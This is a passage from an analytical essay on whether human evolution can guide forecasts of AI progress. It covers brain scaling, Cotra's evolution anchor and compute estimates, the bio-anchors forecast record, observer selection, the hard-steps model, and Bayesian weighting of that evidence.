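The slope would be 3.8 if *Australopithecus* weighed 45 kilograms instead, and 2.0 if it weighed 35 kilograms. The slope is steep because the brain tripled in size while body weight changed fairly little.

The graph also does not show when each species lived. Most of the other mammals on it are alive today and differ in size, while the hominins are spread over millions of years. If the hominin line described how brains scale with bodies, a person weighing 72 kilograms would have a brain about 64 per cent larger than a person weighing 60 kilograms. Living people show nothing close to that difference, and Püschel's team found no link between brain size and body weight within hominin species.

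The same two points also fit the ordinary slope with a rising intercept. At b = 2/3, a body 50 per cent heavier has a brain 31 per cent larger. The rest of the increase, a factor of 2.3, would come from a higher a, meaning a larger brain at every body size. The AI equivalent would be a gain in efficiency at every level of computation, with the same return on each further doubling. Sutskever's inference requires a change in slope, but the graph doesn't show whether the slope or the intercept changed.

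Shared ancestry also makes the hominin line look better supported than it is, because treating Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* as independent data points counts much of the same growth twice.

Even a perfectly measured slope would not show how much ability is gained per unit of computation, because the graph plots neither. Engineers can get a better model by using more computation, but evolution did not produce intelligence by increasing body mass. Brain mass is also an unreliable measure of intelligence, and correcting it for body size doesn't seem to help.

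That leaves an example of a trend with an exception, which gives no date and no estimate of how much a new method would help. Sutskever was right that there was another way to scale, but the better evidence for it came from AI. OpenAI had shown o1 three months earlier, and the model's results improved when it used more computation for reasoning.

In the same talk, Sutskever also argued from biology that a ten-layer artificial network should be able to do whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second, assuming that artificial and biological neurons are computationally equivalent. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* calls this kind of theorising simplistic. That criticism seems fair, since the conclusion depends entirely on an equivalence that nobody has established.

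### Cotra's evolution anchor

Forecasters have been comparing computers with brains for decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 predicted AGI by 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. He and his successors asked when computers would match the brain's speed. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, instead asked how much computation it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a transformative AI, meaning one whose effects would rival those of the Industrial Revolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation.

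The human brain shows that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence, but Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that there is no single answer to how much computation "trained" it. Cotra therefore used six reference points, or anchors. One is the computation in a human brain from birth to age 32. Another uses the size of the human genome, and three combine the brain's computing speed with how neural networks' need for data grows with their size. The largest, the evolution anchor, counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons.

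Cotra's calculation has two main inputs:

- The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds.
- At any time, animals together performed about 10^25 FLOP per second. She gets this from roughly 10^21 nematodes, a group of tiny worms, at 10^4 FLOP per second each.

Multiplying 10^25 by 10^16 gives 10^41 FLOP.

The estimate includes nematodes because they are so numerous. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each come to 7×10^24 FLOP per second, a little less than the nematodes, and there were far fewer people for almost all of history. The figure for a human brain is very uncertain. Cotra cites an estimate of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, each firing 0.1 to 2 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 2×10^15 events per second. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review of her report, also mentions the question of whether the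 branches of a neuron do computing themselves.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent and thought it more likely to be too high than too low. Population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, so evolution may have used far more individuals than an efficient search needs. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because clever animals often die by accident. AI had already progressed faster than evolution on some tasks. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, less than evolution used in a single second.

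Other corrections would raise the estimate. Animals evolved in an environment, and rerunning evolution on a computer would mean simulating that environment too. The computing power this would take became the best-known part of Nuño Sempere's criticism of the estimate in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022). One commenter on the post replied that a graphics card for each human-sized creature might be enough, or ten billion cards at 5×10^14 FLOP per second each. That comes to 5×10^24 FLOP per second, which would raise Cotra's total by only half. But rendering a convincing picture may take much less computing power than simulating a world with realistic food, weather and disease.

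In their draft *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimated an upper bound on the total from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. Converting this energy into computation gave 6×10^40 FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain and 2×10^40 at that of a whole human body. Both bounds are slightly below Cotra's estimate of 10^41, but they are hard to reconcile with the method. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, all the sunlight reaching the Earth over 10^16 seconds would power about 10^47 FLOP at the same efficiency, a million times more than the draft's figures. The draft must therefore either leave out almost all of the sunlight or contain a mistake, so it is weak support for Cotra's estimate.

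A more basic problem is deciding which animals' computation to count. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, in a population of 10^21. But that figure covers all living nematodes, and our ancestors at any one time were only a tiny part of the animals alive. Selection among the rest did nothing to shape our brains. Including them makes sense if we imagine evolution as a search that someone has to repeat in full, including the dead ends, but less sense as an account of what produced humans.

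### Starting the clock at the chimpanzee split

The leap argument suggests a different starting point. If the important step was the one from ape to human, a forecaster could count only the hominins. A rough version takes 10^5 individuals alive at a time, 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain, and seven million years, or about 2×10^14 seconds:

10^5 × 10^15 × 2×10^14 = 2×10^34 FLOP

This is an illustration, not an estimate from the literature. The population is a round number between Hanson's two prehistoric figures. The brain speed is too high for early hominins, whose brains were about a third the size of ours, but a factor of three makes little difference here.

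The result is about five million times smaller than Cotra's. Leaving out worms accounts for a factor of 100,000, and the shorter period accounts for the remaining factor of 50.

| What the count includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| All animals since the first neurons | 10^41 |
| All animals since the chimpanzee split | 2×10^39 |
| Hominins since the chimpanzee split | 2×10^34 |
| 10^5 *Homo sapiens* at a time for 300,000 years | 10^33 |
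| One person from birth to age 32 | 10^24 |

Fossils cannot show which row to use. Each row leaves out a different amount of earlier evolution. The hominin count starts with an ape that could already see, climb, remember, recognise its companions and learn from experience, so it omits the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced that ape's brain. It estimates what it took to turn an ape into a human, but a developer who starts with random numbers has no such brain to build on. The last row leaves out even more, since a newborn baby inherits everything that evolution did to the human brain.

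Modern AI doesn't match any row very well. A new language model starts without an inherited brain, but its training text gives it much of human culture, which no animal in the first row had. Nobody knows how much computation that culture replaces, so it's unclear how far down the table an AI developer should start.

The hominin total is also close to 3×10^34 FLOP, Cotra's median for the anchor she considered most likely. That anchor assumes a neural network that is somewhat more powerful than the brain and learns from tasks lasting hours or days. The agreement is a coincidence, since the two calculations share little except the speed of a human brain, and they would have disagreed if the assumed population had been a million instead of 100,000.

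Actual training runs use far less computation than the evolutionary estimates. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOP. Leading developers now publish little about the computation behind their newest models, but the highest widely cited estimate for a model released in 2025 was Epoch AI's figure of about 5×10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. That is 500 times the computation of the human lifetime in the table, but the run would have to be 40 million times larger to match the hominins and 200 trillion times larger to match all animals.

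These comparisons need adjusting because Cotra's anchors assume the methods of 2020. If better methods have since made each FLOP about three times as useful every year, the 2025 run was worth about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. The evolution anchor, at 10^41 FLOP, is still a trillion times larger. GPT-6 Astra already counts as AGI under some loose definitions, and it is hard to believe that the stricter ones require a trillion times more compute. The evolution anchor therefore now looks like a very generous upper limit and a poor estimate of how much compute AGI will probably take.

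### How the biological anchors have fared

Cotra's full forecast put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asked in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* why this had come to look about twenty years too late, and gave an answer that has little to do with biology.

Alexander relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared forecasts with measurements from Epoch AI. Crox was grading Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's to include AI speeding up AI research, but most of his criticisms apply to both. Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending on AI and the falling price of computation fairly well, but had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was over algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let developers get the same result with less computation. They expected about 30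 per cent a year, and the measured figure was about 200 per cent. Altogether, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

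The table compares the two kinds of error by extrapolating from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020, assuming that effective computation keeps growing at a constant rate.

| Target | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hominins, 2×10^34 FLOP | 2040 | 2031 |
| All animals, 10^41 FLOP | 2052 | 2037 |

Moving the starting point from the first neurons to the chimpanzee split changes the total by a factor of five million, but the date by only six to twelve years. Getting the growth rate wrong changes the date by nine to fifteen years. As long as exponential growth continues, even enormous disagreements about biology lead to fairly short delays. If effective computation only doubled each year, for instance because of shortages of chips or electricity, the same factor would take 22 years to cover.

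The evolution anchor also had little influence on Cotra's median. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the human brain with tasks of hours to days gives almost the same dates. (He puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10^41.) The anchor did affect the late end of the forecast. Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that training would take more computation than evolution had used, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

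Alexander treats the episode as a partial success, because correcting one or two inputs produces a forecast that looks sensible today. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was AGI in 2030. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disagrees, arguing that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, that Cotra got this badly wrong, and that averaging several estimates doesn't help if the method behind them is unsound. Counting nematodes should have been a warning, since what individual worms compute has no bearing on how humans evolved.

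The two posts also disagree about Yudkowsky's criticism that a new method would overtake any forecast based on computation. Alexander thinks that no such change has happened and that reasoning models altered the trend only modestly. According to the reply, reasoning models are close to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because they let developers improve results by using more computation when a model answers, as well as during training. This is a fair point, since Cotra's model did not include that use of computation. But most of the measured error was in algorithmic progress, which the model did include.

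Neither side can yet check the forecast against the event. The claim that Cotra's date of 2050 was twenty years too late is based on newer forecasts, which could also be wrong, and some of them use much the same method. But Epoch measured the growth rates, so Cotra's error there is well established. That error came from a study of image-recognition software.

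## How much a single evolutionary history can tell a forecaster

Cotra's evolution anchor assumes that the amount of computation evolution used to produce human intelligence should be enough to produce it again. That is safe only if the first success wasn't a fluke. As *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* notes, we know of intelligent life on only one planet. We belong to the only lineage there that has built a technological civilisation, so we would observe that success however unlikely it was.

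### Observer selection

Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should manage it before long. This assumes that intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, raise the problem that we would find intelligence in our own evolutionary history however unlikely it was to evolve, just as a survey of lottery winners would find only winners whatever the odds.

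Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the other, there is no such path, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. Either way, any intelligent beings who study their own origins will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet.

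Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which there are more observers.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions with a fair coin. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand, each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would see such a number after heads but only 1 per cent would after tails. If you add self-indication, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times as many people, and seeing your room number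 brings the odds back to even.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved doesn't favour either easy or hard evolution of intelligence, since all intelligent beings would find that they had evolved. The self-indication assumption favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10^1000. Someone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard case is false, even if all other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times as probable. Accepting it also makes people certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, provided they initially gave that any chance at all. These implications are reasons to be wary of basing a forecast on self-indication.

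Observer selection affects the leap argument too. If technological species usually arise through an unlikely leap in ability, nearly every such species will find a leap in its past. The human leap would then be weak evidence of how often a modest change in a mind produces one.

### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter tried to use the timing of human evolution to infer how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and in 1983 Carter took the planet's habitable lifetime to be about 10 billion years. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually took far less time to evolve, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually took far longer, most planets would run out of time, and on the few where intelligence did evolve, it would tend to take a large part of the time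 available. Carter preferred the second explanation. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) defines a hard step as an essential step that was unlikely to happen in the time available.

Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from Hanson. People try to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Each person has one hour, and you hear only from those who open all five. In a typical success, the three hardest locks take between 15 and 20 minutes each. You can't tell from these times which lock was hardest, and they would look much the same if one lock took a million years on average.

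The number of hard steps does leave a trace, because they tend to be evenly spaced. If there are n of them in a habitable period t, the last comes on average at

n·t / (n + 1)

Later estimates cut the Earth's habitable lifetime to between 5 and 6 billion years. If humans arrived four-fifths of the way through that period, the best fit is four hard steps.

Shulman and Bostrom infer from this model that at most one hard step has happened since the human and chimpanzee lines split. If the origin of humans was the last of four hard steps, the other three could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them happened in the last seven million is roughly 0.5 per cent. This is evidence against a series of lucky accidents among hominins, but the leap argument requires only one, and the model is also consistent with there having been no hard steps in that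 period.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. They suggest that low oxygen delayed us, where Carter had found it difficult to think of anything that could have. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only 420 to 400 million years ago, so it has suited people for only about 9 per cent of the Earth's history.

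Mills and colleagues also question whether something that happened once must have been improbable. The first species to acquire an ability may take over the niche and keep others out, or other species may have acquired it and died out without leaving a trace. Human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among hominins before *Homo sapiens* displaced the rest. They offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved that model.

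Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends a revised version of the model that allows for slow environmental change. If the planet needed a total of 1.5 billion years to recover from or adjust to earlier steps, the best fit falls from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson still counts the origin of humans as a hard step, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

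Watson has a point about the period that matters for hominins. A lack of oxygen can explain why nobody like us lived a billion years ago, but not why some 400 million years of breathable air went by before we appeared. Still, a long delay doesn't prove that the final step was improbable, since a long series of easy steps would also take time, and Watson accepts that the alternative is defensible. Astronomers may be able to test it, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps, and very rare if Watson is right. But that would mainly test whether photosynthesis was a hard step, which has little bearing on AI.

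### Crows, apes and octopuses

Other clever animals, such as crows, are better evidence than humans of how easily intelligence evolves, because observer selection guarantees only that we find intelligence in our own lineage.

Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Our line separated from that of birds more than 300 million years ago. Yet *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* reports that some jays plan for the future and that African grey parrots form abstract concepts. According to *Time in mind*, cuttlefish, relatives of octopuses, can remember the circumstances in which they learned something. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* also attributes ape-like abilities to elephants and whales.

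These animals have different kinds of brains. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* compares great apes, whose brains weigh around 400 grams, with crows and parrots, which perform about as well with brains of 1 to 25 grams. In birds, the part of the brain responsible for this performance forms dense clusters instead of the layers found in mammals, although *NSF Workshop Report* describes similarities in the circuits. Social life also varies. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* points out that octopuses and their relatives can learn and remember although they are relatively unsocial, so at least those abilities don't depend on outwitting companions.

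All this makes it unlikely that getting from a simple nervous system to an ape's level of intelligence required extraordinary luck. But the animals may all have benefited from earlier luck. *The Cosmic Zoo* treats a nervous system as the prerequisite for intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once. Similarly, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had, so their repeated evolution doesn't show how easily those proteins evolve.

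Researchers may also be overrating the intelligence of animals such as crows. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* cautions that many of the abilities seen in crows could be adaptations to particular tasks, such as hiding food, and that no test of general ability works across species. Shulman and Bostrom compare such specialized abilities to those of chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be extended to anything else.

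The biggest gap in intelligence is between these animals and us. In a set of slides, Shulman gives three readings of the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from their level, it may be a hard step, or the common ancestor may by luck have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend. We can't tell from clever animals which reading is right, because none of them has reached human-level intelligence. Their existence also doesn't show whether each lineage became clever steadily or in a burst, which a forecaster of AI takeoff wants to know.

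### What limits brains and what limits machines

Even a hundred technological species would be a poor guide to the pace of AI if biological constraints had slowed them all. Brains need a lot of energy. An adult's uses about 20 watts, and a child's uses a much larger share of the body's energy. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that in mid-childhood the brain uses about two-thirds as much energy as the whole body needs at rest. A mutation that enlarged the brain had to help its carriers get enough extra food to fuel it, and Shulman and Bostrom note that extra learning ability is less useful where animals die young.

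Birth sets another limit on brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Some researchers think the energy a pregnant woman can supply matters more. Either way, human babies are born with brains about 30 per cent of adult size, compared with about 40 per cent in chimpanzees. Most human brain growth happens after birth, during a long childhood in which other people have to feed the child.

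Human generations are also long. By a standard approximation, a mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring takes about 2,000 generations, or more than 50,000 years, to spread to everyone in a population of 10,000. By contrast, a company can copy an improved model to all its computers in a day.

Machines also avoid the energy limit, as long as someone pays for their electricity. Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when Shulman and Bostrom were writing their paper, drew about 12 megawatts, as much as 600,000 human brains and more than any animal could get from food. The slow growth of brains over evolutionary time therefore doesn't show that intelligence is hard to improve, since much of the delay may have come from limits on food supply, pelvis size and the length of childhood.

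AI development has its own limits. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a new one takes years to build. Data centres need power stations and transmission lines, which can take just as long. High-quality human text is finite, and for many skilled jobs there is little written material to learn from. Experiments also take time, since training runs can last for months and drug trials have to wait for patients to recover.

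One slow stage can limit how much a whole project speeds up. Suppose thinking takes up 90 per cent of a research project and waiting for experiments takes up the rest. If AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, the project goes only about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it no more than ten times as fast, unless AI also reduced the number of experiments needed.

### Three levels of comparison

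Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, separates the search process from the mind it produces. A useful third level is the mind's effects on the world. In human evolution, the search process was natural selection, the mind was a brain that can learn, and the effects include farming and cities.

The AI counterpart of natural selection is less obvious. It could be the researchers who try out designs, or the automatic training that adjusts a model. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm, which would make training more like a lifetime of learning than like evolution. The choice matters because Cotra's evolution anchor for training compute is 10^17 times as large as her anchor for a human lifetime.

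| Comparison | Level | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Brains took 3 million years to triple in size, so AI will improve slowly | Search process | Badly, because food and generation time set much of the pace |
| Human and chimpanzee brains are alike, so a small change in an AI's design could matter greatly | Resulting mind | Possibly, but nobody knows which changes mattered in hominins |
| Cities came long after modern brains, so AI's effects will lag behind its abilities | Effects on the world | Partly, because institutions still change slowly but software spreads much faster than farming did |

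Both main arguments shift between levels. The leap argument moves from minds to their effects and then to the search process, and the gradual argument often moves from minds to effects. A comparison that holds at one level may not hold at the next, so each shift needs its own support.

### How far the evidence should move a forecast

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to learn from the hominin record, in which brain size grew slowly and technology surged late. The forecaster multiplies the starting odds of one hypothesis against another by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true.

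All the probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose the record is 70 per cent likely if AI progress will be gradual and 60 per cent likely if it will be abrupt. The ratio is 70/60, or about 1.17. Somebody who started at even odds should now give gradual progress a probability of

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.60) ≈ 54 per cent

A forecaster who started at 30 per cent would move only to 33 after considering the evolutionary record, because both sides can explain it. Gradualists expected the slow growth in brain size, and their opponents expected the surge in technology.

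The ratio would be larger if the same cause shaped progress in both human evolution and AI. Suppose that with a shared cause, the evolutionary record is 90 per cent likely if AI progress will be gradual and 10 per cent likely if it will be abrupt, and that without a shared cause, the record is about 67 per cent likely either way. The figures of 70 and 60 per cent then correspond to a one-in-eight chance that the cause is shared.

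| Chance of a shared cause | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 1.17 | 54% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.04 | 67% |
| Certain | 9 | 90% |

Finding out why hominin brains and technology grew as they did, and whether the reason applies to AI, would therefore help more than finding another hundred skulls. More cases would also help, but we have only one. Ten independent technological species with records like ours would each contribute a likelihood ratio of 1.17, and together they would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 82 per cent.

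Direct measurements of AI can move a forecast much further than the hominin record can. Suppose a forecaster gives gradual and abrupt progress even odds, then sees a result that is 80 per cent likely if progress will be gradual and 20 per cent likely if it will be abrupt. That result alone raises the probability of gradual progress to 80 per cent, or to 82 per cent with the hominin record. An equally strong result favouring abrupt progress lowers it to 20 per cent alone, or to 23 per cent with the hominin record.

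Measurements of AI progress may be weak evidence against a future leap. Someone who expects a leap only when AI crosses some future threshold also expects steady progress until then, so a straight line on Epoch's index hardly counts against that view. It would be more useful to measure the supposed cause of the leap, such as how much AI speeds up AI research. Measurements of AI still have an advantage over fossils because they concern the machines themselves and researchers can repeat them every few months.

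### One precedent or none

Defenders of the analogy reply that forecasters can't wait for a larger sample. Nothing like the arrival of machines with human-level intelligence has happened before. They argue that human evolution, though an imperfect precedent, is better than none because it is the only known case in which general intelligence came from something without it.

That is a good reason not to ignore the human case altogether, since 54 per cent is more than 50. The human case also strongly supports the claim that machine intelligence is possible. Moravec compared the evidence from evolution with birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. But nobody could have worked out from birds that powered aeroplanes would arrive in 1903, or that people would land on the Moon within another 66 years.

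Forecasters can also draw on the history of technology, where AI Impacts has looked for discontinuities, as well as economic growth and AI's own record. The reply is therefore weaker when it suggests that the only alternative is to have no precedent. Other inventions resemble the arrival of general intelligence less closely than human evolution does, but there are many more of them. Weighing one close case against many distant ones is partly a matter of judgement, and it is reasonable to give each some weight.

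Forecasters can also use the human case to decide what to look for, such as AI systems that keep what they learn and share it with other copies of themselves. Researchers could then measure how quickly such systems build up skills.
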